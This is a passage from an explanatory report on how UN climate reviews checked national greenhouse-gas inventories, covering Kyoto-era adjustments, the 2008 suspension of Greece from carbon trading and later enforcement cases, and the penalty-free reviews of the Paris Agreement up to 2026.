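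946 kt × 1.02 = 965 kt

The adjustment adds 243 kt to the reported figure. Of this, 224 kt corrects the error and 19 kt is the margin for caution. If the fuel statistics had been unreliable too, the team would have replaced the whole estimate and used a factor of 1.06, which gives 1,003 kt.

If the country had used the same low factor in the base year, the team would not have adjusted that year's figure, because the rules did not allow an adjustment in a country's favour. The substitute would have been 946 × 0.98, or 927 kt, compared with the 722 kt reported, and would have given the country a higher emissions limit.

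### When adjustments cost a country its right to trade

Kyoto countries could buy and sell emission allowances, but only if their inventories were good enough. In decision 15/CMP.1, the UNFCCC set three limits based on adjustments. A country failed the requirements for trading if:

- adjustments raised its total emissions by more than 7 percent in any one target year;
- the yearly percentages added up to more than 20 over the target years reviewed so far; or
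- reviewers adjusted the same key category in three successive years, and that category made up at least 2 percent of its emissions.

A country could be exempt from the third limit if it had asked the Compliance Committee for help before 2008 and was receiving it. A country also failed if it submitted its inventory more than six weeks late, or left out a source that had made up 7 percent or more of its emissions when it last estimated that source.

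The second limit applied to countries whose adjustments were sizeable every year but never exceeded 7 percent. Adjustments of 4.5 percent a year would total 22.5 by the fifth year. The third covered smaller problems that a country refused to fix. If the country in the coal example reported emissions of 30 million tonnes a year, the adjustment would add only 0.8 percent to that total. But household coal would make up 2.4 percent of the total, so if household coal was a key category, three successive adjustments would be enough for the country to fail.

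### Slovakia's fourteen adjustments

It is unclear how often teams made adjustments for 2008–2012, so no single case can be called typical. Slovakia's case is useful because the published documents contain the calculations as well as the outcome. A team visited in August 2011 and eventually recommended 14 adjustments for each of 2008 and 2009.

Nine of them concerned road transport. Slovakia had calculated its road transport emissions with a computer model called COPERT. According to the UNFCCC review report, the team noticed that Slovakia's 2008 emission factors for petrol were lower than in its previous inventory, by about 20 percent for nitrous oxide and about 18 percent for methane. When the team asked why, Slovakia could not explain, because the model had produced the factors.

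To answer the team's question about two gases, Slovakia then sent new estimates from a later version of the model. These also changed its figures for CO2 emissions and fuel consumption, again without a clear explanation, and the fuel figures did not match those of the national statistical office. The team therefore had reason to doubt the CO2 figures as well.

For petrol, the team replaced Slovakia's emission factors with the IPCC defaults and applied the conservativeness factors:

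| Petrol, 2008 | Slovakia's factor | IPCC default | Conservativeness factor | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 (tonnes per TJ) | 71.35 | 73.00 | 1.02 | 74.46 |
| Nitrous oxide (kg per TJ) | 4.03 | 20.00 | 1.21 | 24.20 |

The reviewers' substitute figure for nitrous oxide was six times Slovakia's own, and most of the increase came from the default itself. The substitute added 178 kt of CO2 equivalent to Slovakia's emissions for 2008, while the CO2 adjustment for petrol added 29 kt.

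The IPCC had no default for some of the less common fuels, so the team used averages from other European countries. For methane from biofuels, the average was 12.71 kg per terajoule, but Bulgaria had reported 153.73 and the average of the other 18 countries was about 4.9. The amounts of fuel were so small that this made little difference to Slovakia's total, but it shows how one doubtful entry can distort a substitute based on other countries' data. Four of the team's results were lower than Slovakia's own figures, so the team left them out, as the rules required.

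The other five adjustments concerned industrial gases in products such as foam, fire extinguishers and inhalers. Slovakia had reported that emissions from these products did not occur. The team thought this unlikely, since most developed countries use such products and similar neighbouring countries had reported emissions from them.

Together, the adjustments raised Slovakia's emissions by 396 kt in 2008 and 350 kt in 2009, or 0.8 percent each year. They were far below the limits for taking part in emissions trading, but Slovakia rejected them, and the dispute went to the Compliance Committee's enforcement branch. UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012) describes the July 2012 hearing. Slovakia explained the values it had used in the road transport model, and two invited experts, one of whom had been on the review team, advised that the nine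 transport adjustments were no longer necessary. Slovakia accepted the other five, which added about 46 kt a year. The experts said that Slovakia could have avoided all the adjustments by answering the team's questions properly during the review.

### Did adjustments encourage better evidence?

According to the UNFCCC, adjustments were meant to encourage countries to submit complete and accurate inventories. The argument is that a country with good evidence will produce it if the alternative is a worse figure. Slovakia's case partly supports this. Its evidence removed almost nine-tenths of the adjustments, but it arrived nearly eleven months after the team's visit. By then Slovakia also faced separate allegations about its national system, so the adjustments may not have been why it supplied the evidence.

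The incentive is less clear for a country without good evidence that hopes nobody will notice. Suppose households in the coal example burned 10,000 TJ of coal in the base year and in every target year, and the country's limit was 92 percent of its base-year emissions. The table shows how much household coal would add to the five-year limit and to the emissions counted against it, rounded to the nearest 10 kt.

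| What the country did | Contribution to limit (kt) | Emissions counted (kt) | Result (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the correct factor throughout | 4,350 | 4,730 | 380 over |
| Used the low factor throughout, undetected | 3,320 | 3,610 | 290 over |
| Used the low factor throughout, adjusted in the target years | 3,320 | 4,820 | 1,500 over |
| Used the low factor only in the target years, undetected | 4,350 | 3,610 | 740 under |
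| Used the low factor only in the target years, adjusted | 4,350 | 4,820 | 470 over |

A country that used the low factor throughout would gain only 90 kt over five years if nobody noticed, because its limit would be lower too. If a team adjusted the target years after the limit had been set, the country would be 1,120 kt worse off than if it had been accurate from the start, so it would have a strong reason to get its factor right early.

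By contrast, a country that switched to the low factor only in the target years would gain 1,120 kt if undetected and lose only 90 kt if a team adjusted all five years. Considering only these gains and losses, it could expect to gain from switching unless the chance of an adjustment was above about 92 percent. A country that corrected its figures within the six weeks would lose nothing. The margin for caution was therefore a weak deterrent to deliberate underreporting. Detection and publicity were better protection, because a reviewer could easily spot a sudden fall in the emission factor from 94.6 to 72.2, and the country would then have had to explain itself in public.

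A country's incentive to improve its estimate also depends on reviewers having a figure to replace the one they reject. For household coal, a reviewer could combine an international fuel statistic with an IPCC factor. For a few of Slovakia's fuels, the team had to rely on what other countries had reported. If no other country had estimated a source and the IPCC had no default for it, the team would have had nothing to multiply by a conservativeness factor. It could still have criticised the country's estimate, but the country would have had less reason to improve it.

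## How Greece lost access to carbon trading in 2008

An adjustment could correct a faulty figure, but if the fault lay in the institutions that produced the figures, reviewers had nothing to recalculate and could only report the problem to the Compliance Committee. In April 2008 the committee barred Greece from the Kyoto Protocol's carbon trading because Greece had failed to show that it had a reliable national system for preparing its inventories. It was the committee's first ruling of this kind against any country. Nobody had shown that Greece's emissions total was false, and Greece could not yet have missed its emissions target, since the five-year period for meeting it had only just begun.

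### The committee and its two branches

The parties to the Protocol agreed on the committee's rules at their 2005 meeting in Montreal, where they also settled the rules for adjustments. Decision 27/CMP.1 gave the committee two branches of ten members each, who served as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. The facilitative branch advised countries, helped them find money and technical support, and could warn them early that they risked failing to comply. The enforcement branch, whose members all had to have legal experience, decided whether a developed country had met its emissions target, followed the rules for preparing and reporting its inventory, and qualified for trading.

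The parties elected the ten members of the enforcement branch: one from each of the five UN regional groups, one from the small island states, two from developed countries and two from developing countries. Developing countries would therefore normally hold six of the seats, although they had no emissions limits of their own under the Protocol. The voting rule offset this majority. Members first had to try to reach consensus. If they failed, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes cast, including a majority of the members from developed countries and a majority of the others. An eight-to-two vote would meet the three-quarters requirement, but the decision would still fail if both opponents were among the four members from developed countries.

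### Why the reviewers did not judge the case

If a country did not correct a problem involving a mandatory rule in the time allowed, the review team listed it in its report as a question of implementation, and the secretariat forwarded the report to the committee. Countries could also raise questions about themselves or, with supporting evidence, about one another.

The rules barred review teams from making any political judgement, which would have been difficult to avoid if they had also decided whether to shut a government out of a market. A team of inventory specialists could report that it had been unable to find out who was preparing a country's estimates. Whether this broke a treaty obligation was a legal question, and the country was entitled to dispute the team's account before people who had not written it. Separating the reviews from the decision on penalties probably helped the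 reviews too, since officials are likely to speak more freely to visitors who can't punish them.

The enforcement branch first checked that a question was supported by enough information, was not trivial or ill-founded, and concerned a requirement of the Protocol. If it took the case, the country could reply in writing and ask for a hearing, which was public unless the branch decided otherwise. The country could bring its own experts and comment on all the information the branch considered, but it had to leave the room when the members deliberated. The branch had to give reasons for its decision.

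Cases about the right to trade followed a faster timetable, with maximum periods that added up to about 14 weeks, compared with about 35 under the ordinary procedure. The table compares the main deadlines with the dates in the Greek case.

| Step | Deadline in the fast procedure | Greek case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to take the case | 2 weeks after the branch receives the question | 22 January 2008 |
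| Country's request for a hearing | 2 weeks after notice that the case will proceed | 11 February |
| Country's written reply | 4 weeks after the same notice | 26 February |
| Hearing | 2 weeks after the request or the reply, whichever is later | 4–5 March |
| Preliminary finding | 6 weeks after the notice or 2 weeks after the hearing, whichever is shorter | 6 March |
| Country's further reply | 4 weeks after notice of the finding | 8 April |
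| Final decision | 2 weeks after the further reply | 17 April |

A country could appeal to the full meeting of the parties only if the decision concerned its emissions target and it believed the branch had denied it due process. If three-quarters of the parties voting agreed, the case went back to the branch. Greece could not appeal because the ruling concerned its national system, so it could regain access to trading only by satisfying the branch that it had solved the problem.

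### An inventory that changed hands

Greece had paid an outside body, the National Observatory of Athens, to prepare its inventory. Lialios (2008) writes in the newspaper article *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year* that the environment ministry had not set up its own expert unit, as other countries had. The observatory's contract expired in early 2007, and by his account the ministry did nothing to keep the work going.

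The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) states that the ministry had overall responsibility throughout and took over the technical work from the contractor in the first half of 2007. Greece submitted its inventory for 2005 on 23 November 2007, 222 days after the 15 April deadline.

During the handover, a review team was examining Greece's initial report, which each country submitted so that its emissions limit could be set. Such reviews included a visit and covered the national system as well as the figures. The team could not establish how Greece had divided responsibilities between the bodies involved, or how the contractor had passed on its knowledge to the people taking over. It also did not get to meet those people, so it could not assess their competence. Lialios reports that when UN officials asked for the names of those in charge, they got no direct answers.

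These gaps mattered because the rules on national systems required each country to maintain its institutional and legal arrangements, have enough capacity to do the work on time, and have technically competent staff. Each country also had to archive the data and explain how it had chosen its emission factors. A new team can inherit a spreadsheet without knowing why its predecessors chose a particular factor or which agency supplied the fuel statistics. If the team then makes a mistake or can't answer a reviewer's question, the fault may not appear in the tables until a later year.

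The review team concluded that Greece had not resolved problems with the upkeep of its arrangements, the competence of its staff and its capacity to work on time. It recorded them as a question of implementation, which the committee formally received on 31 December 2007.

### The hearing in March

The enforcement branch voted unanimously to take the case and invited four experts on national systems to advise it. Two had been on the team that reviewed Greece, so they could explain what the team had seen but also had an interest in defending its report. The other two had not taken part in that review.

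The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2008) lists the questions that the branch prepared for them. The branch asked what level of competence the rules required of staff, how other countries met that standard, what "capacity for timely performance" meant and how to measure it. It also asked whether other review teams used the same methods as the team that had visited Greece. The branch had good reason to ask, because the rules call for "sufficient capacity" without stating a number of staff or a qualification. Reviewers also have no standard value for an office's competence comparable to the IPCC default they can use to check a coal emission factor.

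By the hearing on 4 and 5 March, the ministry had given part of the technical work to a new contractor, which Lialios identifies as the chemical engineering department of the National Technical University. Greece told the branch that it had clarified who did what and strengthened its capacity. The branch acknowledged the progress, but this second handover within about a year raised the same doubts as the first. The experts advised that another team would have to visit Greece and review an inventory produced by the new system before anyone could tell whether the system worked.

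On 6 March 2008 the branch adopted its preliminary finding by consensus. It concluded that Greece had been in breach of the rules when the review team completed its report. It said it lacked the information to conclude that Greece had since resolved the problem, but still declared Greece to be in non-compliance. Once the team had established a failure, Greece had to provide evidence that it had fixed it.

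### Why a punctual report did not help

Greece sent the branch further information on 8 April. Its next annual inventory was due on 15 April, two days before the final decision, and Greece did not repeat its earlier seven-month delay. The branch replied that a timely inventory "by itself does not demonstrate compliance" with the rules on national systems.

Submitting the report on time showed only that Greece had met one deadline. Reviewers had not yet examined its contents or met the new staff, whom the first team had not met either. The case had started because the system was vulnerable to a change of contractor, and even a good inventory would not have shown whether it could survive another.

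The branch confirmed its finding on 17 April by eight votes to one. René Lefeber, who had joined the consensus in March, voted against. The decision contains no explanation of his vote. Later that year, the branch agreed that dissenting members could publish their reasons.

The decision had three consequences, which took effect immediately:

- The branch declared Greece to be in non-compliance.
- Greece had three months to submit a plan showing how its national system would keep working through future handovers and how it would arrange for a new review team to visit.
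- Greece could not use the Protocol's trading mechanisms until it had resolved the question. Besides trading allowances, these let countries earn credits from projects that cut emissions in other countries.

The branch did not fine Greece, and it changed neither the Greek emissions figures nor the Greek emissions limit.

### How Greece regained access

Greece submitted its plan on 16 July. The rules required it to include an analysis of what had caused the failure, a list of remedies and a timetable of no more than twelve months. On 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, the branch decided that the plan gave too little information on these points and asked for a revised one. This exchange led the branch to propose that future plans address each required element in a separate section, and that the branch try to assess a plan within four weeks.

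By then another review team had visited Greece. Its report, published on 17 October, resolved most of the doubts, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008). This time the reviewers spoke in detail with the staff and confirmed that the old contractor had handed over its information and data and that the new arrangements were fully in operation. They also found the 2008 inventory considerably better than earlier ones.

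The report described how Greece would avoid a repeat of 2007. The new contract ran for five years. Ministry staff would remain involved in the work throughout, and the contractor would help train them. The ministry had named substitutes to cover for staff who left, and it would keep the archive itself. If it lost another contractor, it would still have the records and some people who understood them.

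Greece submitted a revised plan and asked for reinstatement on 27 October. The branch agreed by consensus on 13 November, 210 days after suspending the country. The July plan had achieved little. The decisive evidence came from reviewers who had met the staff and examined an inventory the new system had produced.

### What the suspension cost

Losing access to carbon trading probably did Greece little direct harm. The Irish Times' *Greece suspended from carbon trading* reported that Greek emissions in 2006 were about 26 percent above their 1990 level, while the country's target allowed an increase of 25 percent. Greece therefore had little need to buy allowances or credits abroad. The European Environment Agency's undated *Greece greenhouse gas extended profile* likewise projects that Greece would meet its target without the trading mechanisms.

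Accounts at the time disagreed about the effect on companies. The Irish Times reported that Greek firms could still use the European Union's own carbon market and one route for trading with former communist countries. Lialios, citing a senior European Commission official, writes that firms could not trade emission rights at all. He counts 152 industrial participants and says the largest emitter, the Public Power Corporation, had joined three carbon funds but had not yet made a transaction. He also describes the suspension as lasting three months, but the decision set no such limit, and the figure probably comes from the deadline for the plan.

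The political embarrassment was easier to see. The EU's environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, was Greek and was trying to persuade China and the United States to cut their emissions. Lialios reports that the Greek ministry attacked Dimas and the campaign group WWF Greece for raising the matter publicly. The Commission was preparing warning letters because Greece's failure also broke EU law. Energia.gr's *EC Clashes with Greece on Emissions* (2008) reports that a week after the final decision, the ministry was still insisting that there was no final decision, while the Commission said the ministry had known the suspension was coming.

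It is therefore hard to say how much of the repair was due to the loss of trading rights. The ministry signed its contract with the university in February, before the suspension but after the branch had taken the case. Lialios attributes the haste to fear of the consequences. Publicity and the prospect of EU legal action also pushed Greece to act, and these pressures would not exist in every country.

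### Canada's missing registry

The committee received its second case, which concerned Canada, on 14 April 2008, three days before it ruled on Greece. When the review team visited, Canada had not set up its national registry, the electronic system in which a country holds and transfers its emission allowances. The registry had still not connected to the international system when the team's report came out on 11 April. Canada blamed its procurement procedures, which it had not begun until July 2007.

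Canada then finished the work while the case was in progress. On 12 June the secretariat published an independent technical assessment that found the registry met the requirements, apart from minor limitations that Canada was to correct before live operations began. After a hearing on 14 June, the branch decided by consensus on 15 June to drop the case, although Canada did not expect to use the registry until around the end of the year.

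In both cases the branch concluded that the country was breaking the rules at the time of the review report. A country with a software problem could show within the fast timetable that the problem was fixed, because specialists could run standard tests on a registry and report the results within weeks. They had no equivalent test for a new inventory office, which first had to produce an inventory that reviewers could examine. A country with an institutional problem could therefore hardly show this in time, however hard it worked.

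Canada welcomed the outcome but objected to the branch's remark about its earlier breach. In a submission of 11 July, it argued that the rules let the branch decide whether a country "is" in non-compliance, but not whether it had been in the past, and asked the branch to delete the remark. The branch treated the case as closed, and the committee printed the objection as an annex to its annual report. Canada's objection to one sentence in a case it had won suggests that an official finding carried some weight even without a penalty.

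By October 2008 the committee had received 36 reviews of initial reports, and only those of Greece and Canada had led to cases. In April the branch had stressed that all review teams should apply the rules in the same way. In October the full committee expressed concern about inconsistent reviews, limited resources and a shortage of experts, and warned that these problems might seriously compromise the reviews it relied on. If one team recorded a weak national system as a question of implementation and another only recommended improvements, two countries with similar faults would face very different consequences.

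### The later cases

The UNFCCC's *Questions of Implementation* lists twelve enforcement cases involving eleven countries. The first two cases were against Greece and Canada, followed by Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia, then a second case against Ukraine and one each against Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein.

Most of the early non-compliance cases arose from failures in national systems. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Bulgaria under the Kyoto Protocol* describes a case much like Greece's, in which Bulgaria's institutional arrangements and technical competence appeared insufficient. The database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol* also traces that case to a national system that did not fully perform its functions. Ukraine's failings extended further into the inventory itself, because its system could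 not represent land use consistently or account for all changes in stored carbon, according to the same database.

Slovakia's case arose from the same review as its disputed adjustments. The branch found that Slovakia's national system was partly impaired, but this did not affect the country's eligibility to trade, as the Climate Litigation Database notes.

| Country | Final decision | Resolved | Days | Lost the right to trade |
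|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 17 April 2008 | 13 November 2008 | 210 | Yes |
| Bulgaria | 28 June 2010 | 4 February 2011 | 221 | Yes |
| Romania | 27 August 2011 | 13 July 2012 | 321 | Yes |
| Ukraine (first case) | 12 October 2011 | February 2012 or later | At least 112 | Yes |
| Slovakia | 17 August 2012 | 4 July 2013 | 321 | No |

Lithuania's case seems to belong with these. The Climate Litigation Database's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* describes it in one line as a failure to demonstrate the capacity to account for emissions under the Protocol's rules. The branch was still considering the case in the year to October 2012, according to the summary of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* for that year.

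These cases took seven to eleven months to resolve where both dates are known. Slovakia kept its trading rights, yet its case took as long as Romania's. The length of a case may therefore depend more on how long it takes to repair a system and have it reviewed than on the severity of the penalty, though five cases are too few to be sure.

Suspension could do more harm to countries that had emissions units to sell. Former communist countries were important sellers in the Kyoto market, and three of the four suspended countries in the table were in this group. While the Bulgarian case was pending, Energy Risk's *Kyoto suspension will disadvantage Bulgarian compliance companies* reported experts' warnings that Bulgarian firms would be unable to take part in European carbon trading.

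Croatia's dispute was instead over the 3.5 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent it had added to its base-year emissions. Croatia relied on a decision in its favour by the parties to the Framework Convention, but the review team considered that the Protocol did not allow the addition, which could have raised Croatia's five-year limit by up to 17.5 million tonnes. The enforcement branch ruled against Croatia on 26 November 2009. Croatia appealed to the UNFCCC on the ground that it had been denied due process, and called the addition essential to meeting its target.

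Croatia's case was still before the branch in the reporting year that began in October 2011, almost two years after the ruling. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol* records that Croatia eventually planned to withdraw its disagreement with the reviewers and ask for its trading rights back. Greece could comply by reorganising an office, but Croatia had to give up emission allowances it believed it had been promised, and it resisted for much longer.

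### A country that left

None of the first eight cases concerned a country that had exceeded its emissions limit. The consequences for that were tougher. The branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from the country's next limit for every tonne of excess, suspend its right to sell allowances and require a plan for meeting the next target.

The branch could apply these consequences only after reviewers had checked the inventories for all five target years and countries had been given another hundred days to buy the allowances they lacked. Canada, whose emissions were well above its limit, gave notice in December 2011 that it was withdrawing from the Protocol. The withdrawal took effect a year later, before the last target year had ended and long before the branch could have ruled.

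Three years earlier, Canada had completed a registry and contested a single sentence to keep a clean record with the same branch. Building a registry was cheap compared with cutting emissions or buying enough allowances to cover the excess. The deduction also depended on a country accepting another limit to deduct from. The branch could therefore put considerable pressure on a government that wanted to stay in the system and could afford to comply, but under the Protocol, any government that found compliance too expensive could leave.

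## How the Paris Agreement reviews reports without penalties

The Paris Agreement kept the Kyoto Protocol's expert reviews but dropped the powers used to enforce them. A review team can no longer replace a country's figure or refer the country to an enforcement branch, and no committee can suspend a country from emissions trading as a punishment. In return, nearly every country agreed to report under a single set of rules.

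### Why governments gave up the Kyoto powers

Only about forty industrialised countries had emissions limits under Kyoto, so the enforcement branch could penalise only them. Developing countries, whose share of world emissions was growing fast, faced no comparable reviews. In 2010 governments agreed on a separate process for them called international consultation and analysis, which UNFCCC's *Composition, modalities and procedures of the team of technical experts* (2013) describes as "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement applied almost the same words to all countries. It gave developed countries a common system that included China and India, and promised developing countries that nobody would use it to punish them.

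The Paris Agreement also changed how targets were set. Governments negotiated their Kyoto limits with one another, and an inventory error could change a country's tradable allowances by millions of tonnes. Under Paris, each government sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and has no legal duty to achieve it. With no common limit to enforce, there was less need for cautious substitute figures or a branch to rule on them. Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto had also shown that penalties had little effect on a government willing to leave.

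| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 countries with emissions limits | All 194 parties, but the poorest countries and small island states report at their discretion |
| Target | A binding limit that governments negotiated | Each country sets its own |
| The team rejects a figure | The team can substitute its own estimate | The team recommends a correction, and the figure stays |
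| The country breaks a reporting rule | The case can go to the enforcement branch | A committee can discuss significant and persistent problems if the country agrees |
| The country sends no report | It can lose its trading rights | The committee writes to it, offers help and may name it publicly |

### What a review team may examine

The parties adopted the detailed rules in December 2018 as decision 18/CMA.1. Under UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018), the review team checks whether a country's report follows the reporting rules, and considers the country's progress towards its target and any support it has given to others. The team then identifies where the reporting should improve and helps developing countries work out what they need to improve it.

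The rules also bar a team from making political judgments or assessing whether a country's target, domestic policies or financial support are adequate. The team may not question the indicators a country has chosen to measure its own progress either. If a country promised to halve its emissions per unit of economic output and its economy then tripled, it could keep its promise while its emissions rose by half. Reviewers could check the emissions figures and the arithmetic, but they could not call the target too weak or object that total emissions would have been a better measure.

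The rules do not explicitly bar review teams from substituting their own estimates for a country's or referring countries for punishment, but teams cannot do either because the rules do not grant them these powers. The secretariat sends every final review report to the compliance committee, so reviewers don't have to decide which countries to report.

The strictest limit on review teams protects developing countries that use the flexibilities in the rules. For example, if such a country lacks the data to calculate the uncertainty of its main categories, it may discuss that uncertainty in words. A team can check that the country has named the rule, the constraint and a date for improvement, but it cannot question whether the country lacks the capacity or whether its timetable is too slow.

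A country's first report normally requires an in-country review, but a developing country that needs flexibility may choose a centralized one. Experts carried out a centralized review of China, the world's largest emitter, in September 2025, according to UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025). Reviewers visited Canberra that same month (UNFCCC, *technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report of Australia*) and had spent a week in Brussels in February (UNFCCC, *expert review of the first biennial transparency report of the European Union*). China may have had good reasons for choosing a centralized review, but the rules did not allow its reviewers to ask what they were.

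### How one word decides the strength of a finding

A finding is a recommendation if the rule behind it uses "shall", and only an encouragement if the rule uses "should", so a minor omission can lead to a stronger finding than a serious weakness.

For example, each country "shall" describe its inventory arrangements, but it only "should" maintain arrangements that can produce an inventory on time. If Greece's 2007 problems had happened under the Paris rules, the review team could have recommended that Greece describe its arrangements properly. The team could at most have encouraged Greece to keep a working inventory office, even though Greece lost its trading rights for failing to do so.

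In an invented case of this kind, the three paragraphs of the published finding might run as follows:

- **The problem.** The report names the environment ministry as the responsible body but does not say who prepares the estimates or keeps the archive.
- **The country's response.** The country explained that its contract with a university had expired and that it was looking for a successor. The team considers that this does not show who now holds the data.
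- **What the country should do.** The team recommends that the country describe the division of work and the archive in its next report, and encourages it to make arrangements that will outlast a change of contractor.

For a developing country, the review team might also record a need for capacity-building, such as training for ministry staff, after discussing it with the country. Decision 18/CMA.1 calls on the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, to pay for help with reporting, and the secretariat also runs training. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) reports that over five months the secretariat held 17 country events for 319 national experts, and that another 373 experts from 112 developing countries attended regional workshops.

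In its next report, a country should explain as far as it can how it is dealing with the findings. A different team must carry out the next review, which prevents one group of experts from defending its own earlier conclusions. However, review teams may not review the country's plans for improving its reporting, so they could not object that the plans were too modest.

### Questions from other governments

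After the expert review, other governments can question the country directly in a stage officially called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. It covers the country's target and any financial support it provides, and governments can draw on both its inventory and the experts' report.

An online platform opens for written questions three months before a meeting. The country being questioned should answer a month before the meeting, or two weeks before if it is a developing country that needs the time. It may ignore late questions and may say that a question is out of scope. At the meeting it gives a presentation, and any other party can ask about it. The secretariat then publishes the questions, the answers and a recording.

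This is the only stage at which the public can watch a government answer questions about its report, because the experts' exchanges with the country are private. It is also meant to include governments that have not reported. If a report is more than twelve months late, the secretariat must arrange for the country to take part anyway. The rules do not specify what happens if the country refuses.

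Talley, Hedger, Simeonova and colleagues (2026) find in *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* that this stage has attracted far less attention from governments and civil society than its designers envisaged, which they call the system's main shortfall. The lack of attention matters more under Paris than it would have under Kyoto, because publicity is one of the few pressures left.

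### What the compliance committee can do

Unlike Kyoto's enforcement branch, the Paris Agreement's compliance committee cannot impose penalties. UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* requires it to be expert-based, facilitative and non-adversarial. It has 12 members, who may be scientists, engineers or economists as well as lawyers. The committee can talk to a government, help it find money or advice, recommend an action plan or issue a finding of fact.

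*Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the “Era of Implementation”* (2026), by the US climate policy organisation C2ES, lists four ways the committee can take up a matter. A country can refer itself. The committee can act without being asked if a country fails to submit a target or a mandatory report, or fails to take part in the public questioning. It can look into systemic problems that affect many countries. It can also consider "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a country's report and the rules, but only if that country consents.

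The committee therefore has more freedom to act on a missing report than on a bad one. Anyone can check on the secretariat's website whether a report has arrived, but judging its contents requires interpreting the rules and the reviewers' findings. The committee had received 43 final review reports by July 2026, but UNFCCC's *17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) records that the committee was still discussing what "significant" and "persistent" should mean. "Persistent" is hard to apply for now because no country has yet had more than one review under these rules.

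The committee must also base such a case on the recommendations in the review report and the country's written comments. It therefore seems unable to consider a weakness for which reviewers issued only an encouragement, such as a poorly staffed inventory office, even if the country agreed to discuss it.

The first reports were required from 119 parties by 31 December 2024. By 10 July 2026, 105 had submitted everything required and 14 had not. The committee had been writing to the late parties since 2025, but only one of them had completed its submission since the committee's previous meeting in March.

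The committee's members struggled to agree even on publicity. In July, 12 countries had failed to submit a target, a report or both, and had answered none of the committee's letters. Members disagreed over whether to name them, as they had in March, but settled the matter in September. The committee's annual report named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays an account by Climate Home News. By then they were the only countries that had submitted neither document and had never replied. The committee invited them to a meeting in early 2027. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Senegal are among the least developed countries, so their reports were optional and only their missing targets broke the rules.

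### The first round of reviews

By 17 November 2026, the secretariat had received 140 first reports and teams had completed 112 reviews, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Governments did not adopt this draft, which was prepared for the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, for reasons unrelated to the reviews. The 137 reports received by a slightly earlier date covered about 85 percent of global emissions, according to WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026).

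The reviews began slowly. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026) gives a total of 50 completed in 2024 and 2025. Teams finished another 34 by 10 July 2026 and 28 more by mid-November. That left 28 reports still awaiting a completed review, with the second round of reports due on 31 December 2026.

Readers have to wait longer still, because a team may take months to finish its report after the review week. Teams had conducted 84 reviews by July, but only about half had led to a final report. The delay was particularly clear for developing countries. A technical paper by UNFCCC (2026) draws on 91 of their transparency reports but only 17 published reviews, all that were available at the end of May.

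A shortage of trained people does not seem to be the main cause. The secretariat had certified 1,700 experts by June 2025, according to Global Issues, while EnviroNews Nigeria reports that the 50 reviews of 2024 and 2025 involved just over 300. Some certified experts were probably unable to take time off from their jobs, and a sector expert cannot replace a lead reviewer. But money is a constraint. Voluntary contributions from governments partly funded these reviews, and the compliance committee stressed in July that the process needed sufficient funding. The committee itself was consulting countries by video because it could not afford to meet them in person.

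Reviewers have also disagreed about how to apply the rules. The Kyoto committee complained of inconsistent reviews in 2008, when teams were examining a few dozen similar reports. Paris teams have to deal with a much wider variety of targets and levels of expertise. In May 2026, 87 experts attended a meeting of lead reviewers in Bonn and agreed on guidance for eight recurring problems. According to UN Climate Change's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026), a major focus was progress towards targets, which teams had reviewed in differing ways. The guidance covers, among other things:

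- how to apply the flexibility provisions;
- how to treat targets that depend on outside support;
- how to use indicators and projections when considering progress;
- what to do about information missing from the tables;
- how to identify and prioritise capacity-building needs.

The secretariat has also built an internal database of the issues that reviewers raise. It showed the database to the compliance committee in July, and the committee thought it could help identify significant and persistent problems. The database could also make it easier to see whether two teams had treated the same fault differently.

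In the Philippines' review, six experts from Türkiye, India and Australia spent five days questioning officials from the climate commission, the statistics authority and the ministries for energy, transport and agriculture, according to SunStar's *PH, UN experts work together to strengthen climate transparency and action*. The commission's deputy head described the review as a chance to strengthen the country's systems. Officials are unlikely to say otherwise in public, but they had less to fear from the reviewers than Greek or Slovak officials had under Kyoto.

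### Reviews of carbon trading

The Paris Agreement also has a carbon market, where errors can again be worth money. Under Article 6.2, one country can pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own target. If a rich country pays for electric buses in a poorer one, the poorer country must add the saved emissions back when it reports on its own target. Otherwise both countries would count the same reduction.

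Separate expert teams review the reports on these trades, using the UNFCCC's (2023) guidelines. By June 2026 the teams had declared inconsistencies in every review they had carried out, according to Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026).

Carbon Pulse attributes the results to common reporting pitfalls, so they do not show that every trade was unsound. But a result that every country receives does little to help a buyer distinguish a missing entry from a reduction that two countries have both counted. Negotiators and observers therefore asked how the reviews could identify the major concerns, and how countries and reviewers could resolve problems over several exchanges instead of one.

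The compliance committee heard about these reviews at its July meeting, while it was still looking for its own criteria. In November, COP31 adopted guidance on the Article 6 carbon markets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

### When the United States stopped reporting

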